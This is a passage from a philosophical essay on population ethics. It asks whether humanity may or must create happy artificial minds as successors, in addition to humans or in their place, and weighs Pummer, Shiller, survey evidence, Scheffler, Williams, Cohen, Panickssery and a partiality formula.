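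Pummer agrees with Aaron that happiness can justify suffering without obliging us to create anyone. He holds that the suffering in a life is a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness is only a permitting reason to create it. Parents may therefore have a child who will be happy for 60 years and suffer for six months. It is less obvious that one person's happiness can justify another's suffering. Pummer imagines a button that creates Albert, who will be happy for 60 years, and Zara, whose life will contain only six months of suffering. Many people think pressing it would be wrong. But if happiness could justify suffering only in the same life, it would be wrong to create billions of very happy people along with one who was slightly miserable. Pummer finds this too extreme, and concludes that other people's happiness also has some permitting force, though less than happiness in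 the same life.

Suppose that in the company's case, each point of misery has one unit of requiring weight, and each point of happiness in another life has *k* units of permitting weight. The company may then go ahead as long as *k* is at least about 0.001. If the bad lives are at −400 instead of −80, *k* must be at least about 0.005, which is still only a two-hundredth of the weight given to misery.

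But Pummer doesn't think welfare points simply add up. He suspects that billions of very happy lives could justify creating someone who suffers for 60 years, but that no number of barely happy lives could. On his view, a million minds at 80 may well justify creating a thousand slightly miserable ones, while a million tiny minds with a welfare of 1 might not justify creating even one life of torment. He gives no rule for the cases in between, including the one where the bad lives are at −400. His view is vague, but it avoids implying that almost every future population would be wrong to create. Even where creating the million minds is permissible, the company does nothing wrong if it declines.

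### What Pummer's theory implies for successors

The theory has a problem that resembles greediness. Pummer finds it plausible that we could permissibly perform an act very likely to create 10²⁰ happy people even if that meant failing to save 100 existing people, though he doesn't treat this as essential to his view. If he is right, successors' happiness might excuse someone who let humans die for their sake, even though it can never require humans to give way to them. We could avoid this by saying that the happiness of possible minds offsets only the misery of other possible minds, but we would need to explain why.

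Pummer adds that happiness can *silence* a requiring reason, so that it no longer counts. Suppose that pressing a button would save Fred from breaking his toe and would also create a mind that will be very happy and suffer a little. Pummer thinks you must press it, because the mind's happiness silences the reason its suffering gives against creating it, leaving only the reason to save Fred's toe. We could therefore be obliged to create a successor, but for Fred's sake rather than the successor's. If the button created the company's million minds instead, there might be no such obligation, because nothing in the miserable minds' own lives makes up for their suffering.

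The selection case is less comfortable for him, because his verdict depends on how each being's welfare is made up:

| Being at 50 | Being at 80 | May we create the being at 50? |
|---|---|---|
| 80 good, 30 bad | 80 good, 0 bad | No |
| 50 good, 0 bad | 80 good, 0 bad | Yes |
| 51 good, 1 bad | 81 good, 1 bad | No |

In the second row neither being suffers, so neither has a complaint. In the third, the happier being's extra happiness weakens the reason its suffering gives us not to create it, while the other being's suffering counts in full. It is strange that adding one bad point to each life makes a permissible choice wrong. Pummer says we should distrust our intuitions about lives without any suffering because we can hardly imagine them. He has to describe an adult who pops into existence on an empty planet and is never even bored. But some people hope engineers will build roughly this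 kind of being, so the second row may matter most for artificial minds.

### What people think about creating lives

Broome calls neutrality our most common intuition, and many philosophers have assumed that ordinary people share it. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested this assumption in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They then rated whether adding one person would make the world better or worse, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better).

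Participants gave an average rating of 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. If they had accepted neutrality, the first figure would have been close to 4. Their ratings also showed no asymmetry, since they thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person made it worse. They gave 4.23 for a person whose life was neutral, which suggests a slight preference for adding people. The sample was small, but a follow-up with 402 Americans recruited through a different website also found that participants thought it good to add happy people and bad to add unhappy ones. The follow-up varied how many people the world already contained.

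People seem to give suffering more weight than happiness when they judge a whole population. Caviola and colleagues asked 474 participants what share of a world's people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. Those who judged a population in which the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured said about 76% on average. In another experiment, participants were told that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense. Their average answer was lower, at about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

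People may be more cautious when they have to act. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports a study in which people wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. The company's million minds would still far exceed that ratio, with 999 good lives for each bad one. But an average doesn't show whether some people would refuse at any ratio. In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, 14 people could press a button to give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of intense pleasure. All of them refused, and 13 said that no number of people receiving the pleasure would change their minds.

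Caviola and colleagues also describe surveys by the economist Dean Spears. In one, he asked whether the quality of a possible child's life was relevant to a couple's decision about having another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought that a future full of happiness and one full of suffering were both relevant, and only 15% thought that suffering alone was. In another survey, however, 69% thought a smaller population of bad lives was better than a larger one, while only 35% thought a larger population of good lives was better than a smaller one. That looks more like an asymmetry, although some participants were probably worried about overpopulation.

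The Unjournal commissioned two evaluations of the work by Caviola and colleagues. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. He expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose, and thinks the asymmetry may appeal more when it helps avoid the repugnant conclusion. Reinstein, who summarised the evaluations, calls the research a strong start but wants follow-up work before anyone is confident about what people in general believe.

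### How much intuitions can settle

These results count against treating neutrality as too obvious to need an argument. They are much weaker evidence about the asymmetry as a claim about reasons. Participants rated how good a world with an extra person was, and someone could give it a 7 and still think that a couple does nothing wrong by having no children. Spears came closer by asking about a decision, but a fact can be relevant to a decision by permitting a choice without requiring it. The questions were also about human beings, and people might answer differently about machines.

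Popular opinion wouldn't prove the total view either. Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, a preference hardly anyone would defend on reflection. Nor could a survey rescue exact neutrality from Broome's first argument, because the contradiction would remain whatever people believed. For the addition case, a more useful survey would ask people whether leaving the 100 units idle would be wrong, and compare their answers with how good they think the minds' existence would be.

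## When a reason to create becomes an obligation

A person could think it a waste to leave the 100 units idle and still deny that it would be wrong. If the good lives of successors give us a requiring reason to create them, we are obliged to do so unless something prevents the obligation. To separate the two judgments, this person could point to the burden on people who already exist, the fact that refusing wrongs nobody, the lack of anyone whose duty it would be, or our right to favour our own kind.

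### How strong Shiller's conclusion is

Shiller gives reasons for replacing humanity but writes that he is "neither affirming nor denying that we have a moral obligation" to do so. He allows that we may do nothing wrong by keeping our species going, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may give us "final moral license" to choose what kind of children to have. He claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

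"Good" and "decent" suggest different standards. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson contrasted the Good Samaritan, who goes out of his way to help a stranger, with the Minimally Decent Samaritan, who does the least we can expect of anyone. We blame people only for falling short of minimal decency. Since Shiller thinks we may do nothing wrong by refusing, he presumably means the higher standard.

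But his argument seems to support something stronger, because it treats failing to benefit future generations much like harming them by polluting. He writes that if we must not choose lower levels of well-being for the future, we should expect to be "symmetrically obliged" to choose higher ones. If the two cases are parallel, continuing the human species when we could easily replace it would be as wrong as polluting.

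Shiller can avoid this result only if parents have an excuse that polluters lack. Reproductive autonomy might be one, because a right to have children doesn't include a right to burn coal. It is harder to use the burden on parents as an excuse, because his principle already applies only when the burden on us is comparatively low.

### Cost and moral options

People call a moral theory too *demanding* when following it would take away much of what makes their own lives worth living. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we must ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, we must also give to famine relief until giving more would mean sacrificing something of comparable importance. A duty to create good lives could require even more of us, because the duty to feed the hungry ends when everyone has enough to eat, while we could keep creating minds until we ran out of resources.

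Many philosophers reply that we have *moral options*, which are permissions to do less good than we could. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler argued that each person may give extra weight to her own interests. Suppose you may give your own welfare ten times the weight of anyone else's. You may then refuse to give up 10 points of welfare to create a mind with a welfare of 80, because your loss counts as 100. But you may not refuse if you would lose only 5 points, because that loss counts as 50.

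It is less clear that a whole society has such an option. Scheffler justifies the option by arguing that a person has her own point of view, from which her projects matter far more than they do in the total value. A society has no point of view apart from those of its citizens, so any option it has must come from theirs.

Suppose a society of 1,000 people can create 100 artificial minds by taking 0.1 points of welfare from each citizen. The minds gain 8,000 points in total and the citizens lose 100. Even if we give the citizens' loss ten times the weight, it counts as only 1,000, so they may not refuse. But they could then create another 100 minds at the same loss, and keep repeating this. After 300 rounds, each citizen has lost 30 points, and someone who began at 50 has 20.

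Scheffler's sort of permission doesn't let the citizens stop, because the minds gain eighty times what the citizens lose, both in each round and in total. The citizens may stop only if there is a limit on the total sacrifice that morality can require of a person, however much good the sacrifice would do. Such a limit seems plausible, because we don't think someone who has already given away half her income must keep giving just because the next donation would be as effective as the first.

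Shiller's condition about low cost is ambiguous in the same way. If we compare our loss with our successors' gain, even a ruinous loss could be comparatively low, because the gain might be astronomical. But he also says that the last humans should be able to live in relative comfort, which suggests a limit on the sacrifice itself. On that reading, the condition would excuse a society from impoverishing itself for its successors, but not from making a small sacrifice.

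### Whether refusing wrongs anyone

If you borrow £100 from Ann, you have a duty *to Ann* to repay it. She can demand the money or let you off, and you wrong her if you keep it. Philosophers call this a *directed duty*. No successor can be owed its own creation in this way, because if we refuse to create it, there is nobody we have wronged.

If every duty were owed to someone, we could have no duty to create successors for their own sake. But some acts seem wrong even though they wrong no one. Suppose the last person on Earth burns every painting in the Louvre for fun just before she dies. Many people think she does something wrong, though no one is left for her to wrong. Parfit's example of the fourteen-year-old girl also suggests that a choice can be wrong without being worse for the child it affects.

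Parfit's example is weaker support for a duty to create, because it includes a child whose life goes less well than another child's could have. If we create nobody, nobody's life goes badly. *Eigenism* offers another way to argue for a duty without a victim. It treats future people as a continuation of a pattern we already carry, so damaging the future damages something of our own. But this looks like a duty to ourselves, and it is unclear why we can't release ourselves from a duty we owe only to ourselves.

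An undirected duty to create successors, if there is one, would probably be weaker than a directed duty in at least one way. It wouldn't entitle us to break promises to living people or take what belongs to them. Similarly, a museum director has a duty to preserve the paintings in her care, but she may not take a visitor's savings to pay for the restoration.

The obligation might also leave us a lot of freedom about how to fulfil it. Kant thought that we must help others but may to some extent choose whom to help and when. If we must do some good in the world, and creating happy minds is one way of doing it, then someone who spends her life fighting malaria has done her part. She would have a duty to create successors only if no other good could substitute for creating them.

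### Who would have the duty

Nobody is obliged to do what they can't, and almost nobody could build a successor alone. An ordinary person could at most have a duty to contribute, by paying taxes or supporting research, and the limits on what we can ask of them would apply to that duty too.

A few firms might be able to create successor beings. Ability sometimes gives a particular person a duty, as when someone is drowning and only one person on the beach can swim. But the swimmer doesn't settle anyone else's future by going in. A firm that set out to replace humanity would be deciding for billions of people who had never given it the authority. Its ability might give it a duty to run happy minds on hardware that nobody else needs, but not a duty to decide who inherits the Earth.

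Governments have more authority, but they hold it on behalf of particular people. *Eigenism* asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that turns electricity into bliss thousands of times more intense than ours. It answers that selling them would be a betrayal, because public offices are *fiduciary*, meaning that officials must use their powers for the community that granted them. A utilitarian could object that trustees also have duties to outsiders, since a trustee may not steal even to benefit the people she serves. That is true, but refusing to create a mind isn't theft, because a mind that doesn't exist has nothing to lose. The charge of betrayal would be much weaker if the city had electricity that none of its residents could use or sell.

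That leaves humanity as a whole, which is what Shiller's phrase "as a species" suggests. Humanity has no procedure for making decisions, so it is odd to say that it has failed in its duty. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that an unorganised group can be responsible for failing to organise itself when any reasonable person would see the need. For example, strangers who could free a trapped man by lifting a beam together can't excuse their failure to do so by saying they had no leader. But hardly anything about successors is as obvious as what the groups in Held's cases should do. At most, humanity might now have a duty to develop ways of deciding together whether to create successors.

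### Reproductive autonomy and consent

Reproductive autonomy is the freedom to decide whether to have children, and with whom. It protects people from interference such as forced sterilisation or forced pregnancy. But we can have a right to do something that we ought not to do. For example, a man has a right to vote for the worse candidate out of spite, but his vote is still wrong. So reproductive autonomy can't by itself show that it is permissible to go on having human children.

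The moral licence Shiller mentions would go further, because a couple who used it would do nothing wrong. Such a licence is plausible for something as intimate as having a child. If no couple does wrong by having a child, it is hard to see what humanity does wrong by continuing. People who each act permissibly can still produce a bad result together, as when every boat takes a modest catch and the fish disappear. A quota on each boat would solve that problem, but a quota of no human children would violate the freedom that made each couple's choice permissible.

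Autonomy is a weaker defense for refusing to build an artificial mind than for refusing to become pregnant, because switching on an idle computer doesn't involve the use of one's own body. The computer's owner may have property rights in it, but these are a weaker excuse when using it would require no sacrifice from the owner.

Shiller doesn't defend forced replacement, but he doesn't say how many people would have to agree to replacement. A couple can decide to have an artificial child instead of a human one without asking their neighbours. But if nearly everyone did this, the remaining humans would live in a world they had never accepted, run mostly by successors. If everyone had to agree, one person could block the change, but if a majority were enough, the minority might lose the world they wanted for their children.

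People who agreed to the first steps might also object to the later ones. A commenter on Nina Panickssery's *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks most people might eventually regard creating an unenhanced human as child abuse. If they made it a crime, a change that began with free choices would end by force. People would therefore need a lasting right to have human children, in addition to consent at the start, and with that right humanity might never die out.

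### Williams on the human prejudice

It is usually permissible to save your brother from drowning instead of two strangers. Perhaps we may favour humans over successors for a similar reason. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this sort of loyalty in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) sets out and defends Williams's argument.

Williams denies that anything matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Human beings matter to us, and he thinks we need no deeper justification for caring about them. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how intelligent they are.

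Williams's opponents, whom he calls *personists*, think that rationality, self-awareness or some similar property is what matters, whatever species has it. Williams asks why these properties should matter. If they matter because we care about them, then being human matters too, since we also care about that. If they are supposed to be simply better, the personist seems to be appealing to the universe's point of view after all.

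He then imagines aliens who are wiser and morally better than us, and who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Williams suspects that a consistent personist would have to collaborate with them. The rest of us could resist out of loyalty to our species, as a people might resist a conqueror who wanted to absorb their culture. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes this question in defending animal experiments against a similar story about aliens. It argues that truly moral aliens would not experiment on us, so the question would arise only if the aliens were malevolent.

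Singer replied in 2009 that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubt look like treason. Savulescu objects that a racist could treat race exactly as Williams treats humanity, as a basic reason that needs no defence. He also denies that personists have to believe in a cosmic point of view, since they can appeal to properties that human beings value and to the badness of suffering. Grau answers that Williams is describing how our loyalties work, and that a fact about us can be deep even if we might have been different.

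Grau may be right about what Williams meant, but the depth of an attachment doesn't justify it, since racism has often been deep too. Savulescu's objection seems strong against using our loyalty to excuse harming outsiders, but it is weaker here because we don't harm possible successors by continuing to have children. We accept a couple's preference for raising their own child rather than adopting, though we would condemn it if it led them to starve the child next door.

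### Loyalty, rights and force

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander (2024) imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth. He bets that even Larry Page, who accused Elon Musk of speciesism, would want humanity to win. Alexander attributes this to our rights to life, liberty and property rather than to loyalty to our species. He argues that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He says he would be most willing to accept AIs as our successors if they didn't replace us by force, and he would also want them to be conscious, distinct individuals who care about things like art and philosophy.

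Alexander's explanation is better than Williams's, because an alien child would have the same rights against us, but it only rules out violence. In the replacement case, no one kills or robs anybody, so these rights give us no reason to prefer the 10 humans to the 100 minds.

Panickssery objects even to peaceful replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would never sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She concedes that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She could accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next, and she thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

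A commenter replies that he also has a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Shiller likewise warns that attachment to our own existence leads to familiar biases in favour of our own sex, race or species. These replies show that we can't defend a preference just because we are born with it. But the wish for human descendants doesn't involve hurting anyone, and most people still endorse it on reflection. To show that there is no duty to create successors, Panickssery only has to show that people may reasonably prefer human descendants, not that replacement would be wrong. The comparison with families makes it plausible that this preference is reasonable.

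### Cohen on keeping what we have

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we should be biased in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something better. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, explain the two attitudes behind this bias. One is to value a particular thing for its own sake, and not only for the amount of value it contains. Someone with this attitude might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid of Giza even if we could build a finer one in its place. The other is to value something because of our connection with it, as a family might keep a shabby dining table that a dead relative had made. Cohen thought both attitudes were appropriate towards human beings, who are valuable creatures and are also *us*.

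His conservatism applies most directly to people who already exist. The 10 humans in the replacement case don't exist yet, so he would have to say, as Frick does, that humanity itself is the thing worth keeping.

Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias, though we should then mourn what we have lost. In the replacement case, someone who gave humanity's welfare ten times its usual weight would still have to choose the minds, by 8,000 to 5,000. So Cohen's bias can block the duty only if it is very strong or if humanity's value can't be measured in points of welfare.

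Pugh and colleagues add that the bias may just be a liking for what we are used to. They also argue that partiality for humanity could at most limit how far we should enhance ourselves. Such a limit might still matter a great deal here, because replacing humanity goes further than any enhancement.

### Valuing new minds by their ties to us

*Eigenism* turns partiality into a formula. Each individual or community *u* has a pattern, made up of things like memories, relationships, customs and projects. The value of an outcome from its point of view is

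*S*ᵤ = the sum of *c*ᵤ(*i*) × *w*(*i*) over every being *i*

Here *w* is a being's welfare and *c* is the share of the pattern that the being carries, which the paper calls connectedness. If several beings carry the same part, they divide the credit for it. Scheffler merely permits people to give their own projects extra weight, but on this view it is correct to do so.

The paper argues that the formula prevents replacement. Suppose that *M* newcomers join *N* existing members, and that all they have in common with the community is the generic part of its pattern, such as its language. If this part makes up a fraction *g* of the whole, the value changes by about

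*M* ÷ (*N* + *M*) × *g* × (newcomers' welfare − members' welfare)

Adding newcomers whose lives are barely worth living to a community of flourishing members makes the community worse off, but only because the newcomers are worse off than the members. If the newcomers are super-beneficiaries, the community gains.

Suppose that 10 humans with a welfare of 50 carry a community's whole pattern, a fifth of which is generic. The value is then 50. If 100 artificial minds with a welfare of 80 join them, it rises to about 55.5. If the minds replace the humans, the other four fifths of the pattern disappear and the value falls to 16. The formula counts against this replacement only because the minds don't carry what was distinctive about the humans. If engineers built minds that carried more than 62.5% of the pattern, the community would have to prefer them to the humans under the formula.

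The formula also has odd results when nobody is replaced. A million minds at 80 couldn't raise the value above 56, because they would share credit for the same fifth of the pattern. If the newcomers had a welfare of 40 instead, the value would fall by about 1.8, although their lives would be good and the humans would be no worse off. Many people will find it hard to believe that creating someone happy is bad merely because her neighbours are happier.

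### Why the addition case is different

The strongest objections to a duty in the replacement case have little force in the addition case:

| Consideration | Replacement case | Addition case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to existing people | May excuse them, if they badly want human descendants | Excuses no one, because there is no cost |
| Refusal wrongs nobody | Rules out a duty only if every duty is owed to someone | The same |
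| Who may decide | No firm or government has the authority to end humanity | Whoever controls the idle resources could act |
| Reproductive autonomy | Protects people who want human children | Hardly applies |
| Partiality and conservation | May permit us to prefer humans | Give no reason to refuse, because nothing is lost |

Cohen's bias, for instance, is a reason not to demolish the Great Pyramid, but it doesn't count against building a second one in an empty part of the desert. Panickssery's love of her family gives her no reason to object if happy strangers appear on a distant island and never need anything from her. So if we have a requiring reason to create good lives, and some duties are owed to nobody, it seems we would have a duty to create the 100 minds in the addition case. We can't deny this by appealing to loyalty or to the burden on us, so we would have to reject one of those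 two assumptions.

Real choices are seldom so simple, because resources that nobody is using today could help living people or their children later. The minds would also have claims once they existed. Suppose 100 humans share 1,000 units of resources, and the 100 minds, which first ran on spare hardware, become entitled to an equal share per head. The humans would then lose half of what they have. They might have good reason to refuse to create the minds, unless they could arrange for the minds to live well on the spare hardware without needing anything more.
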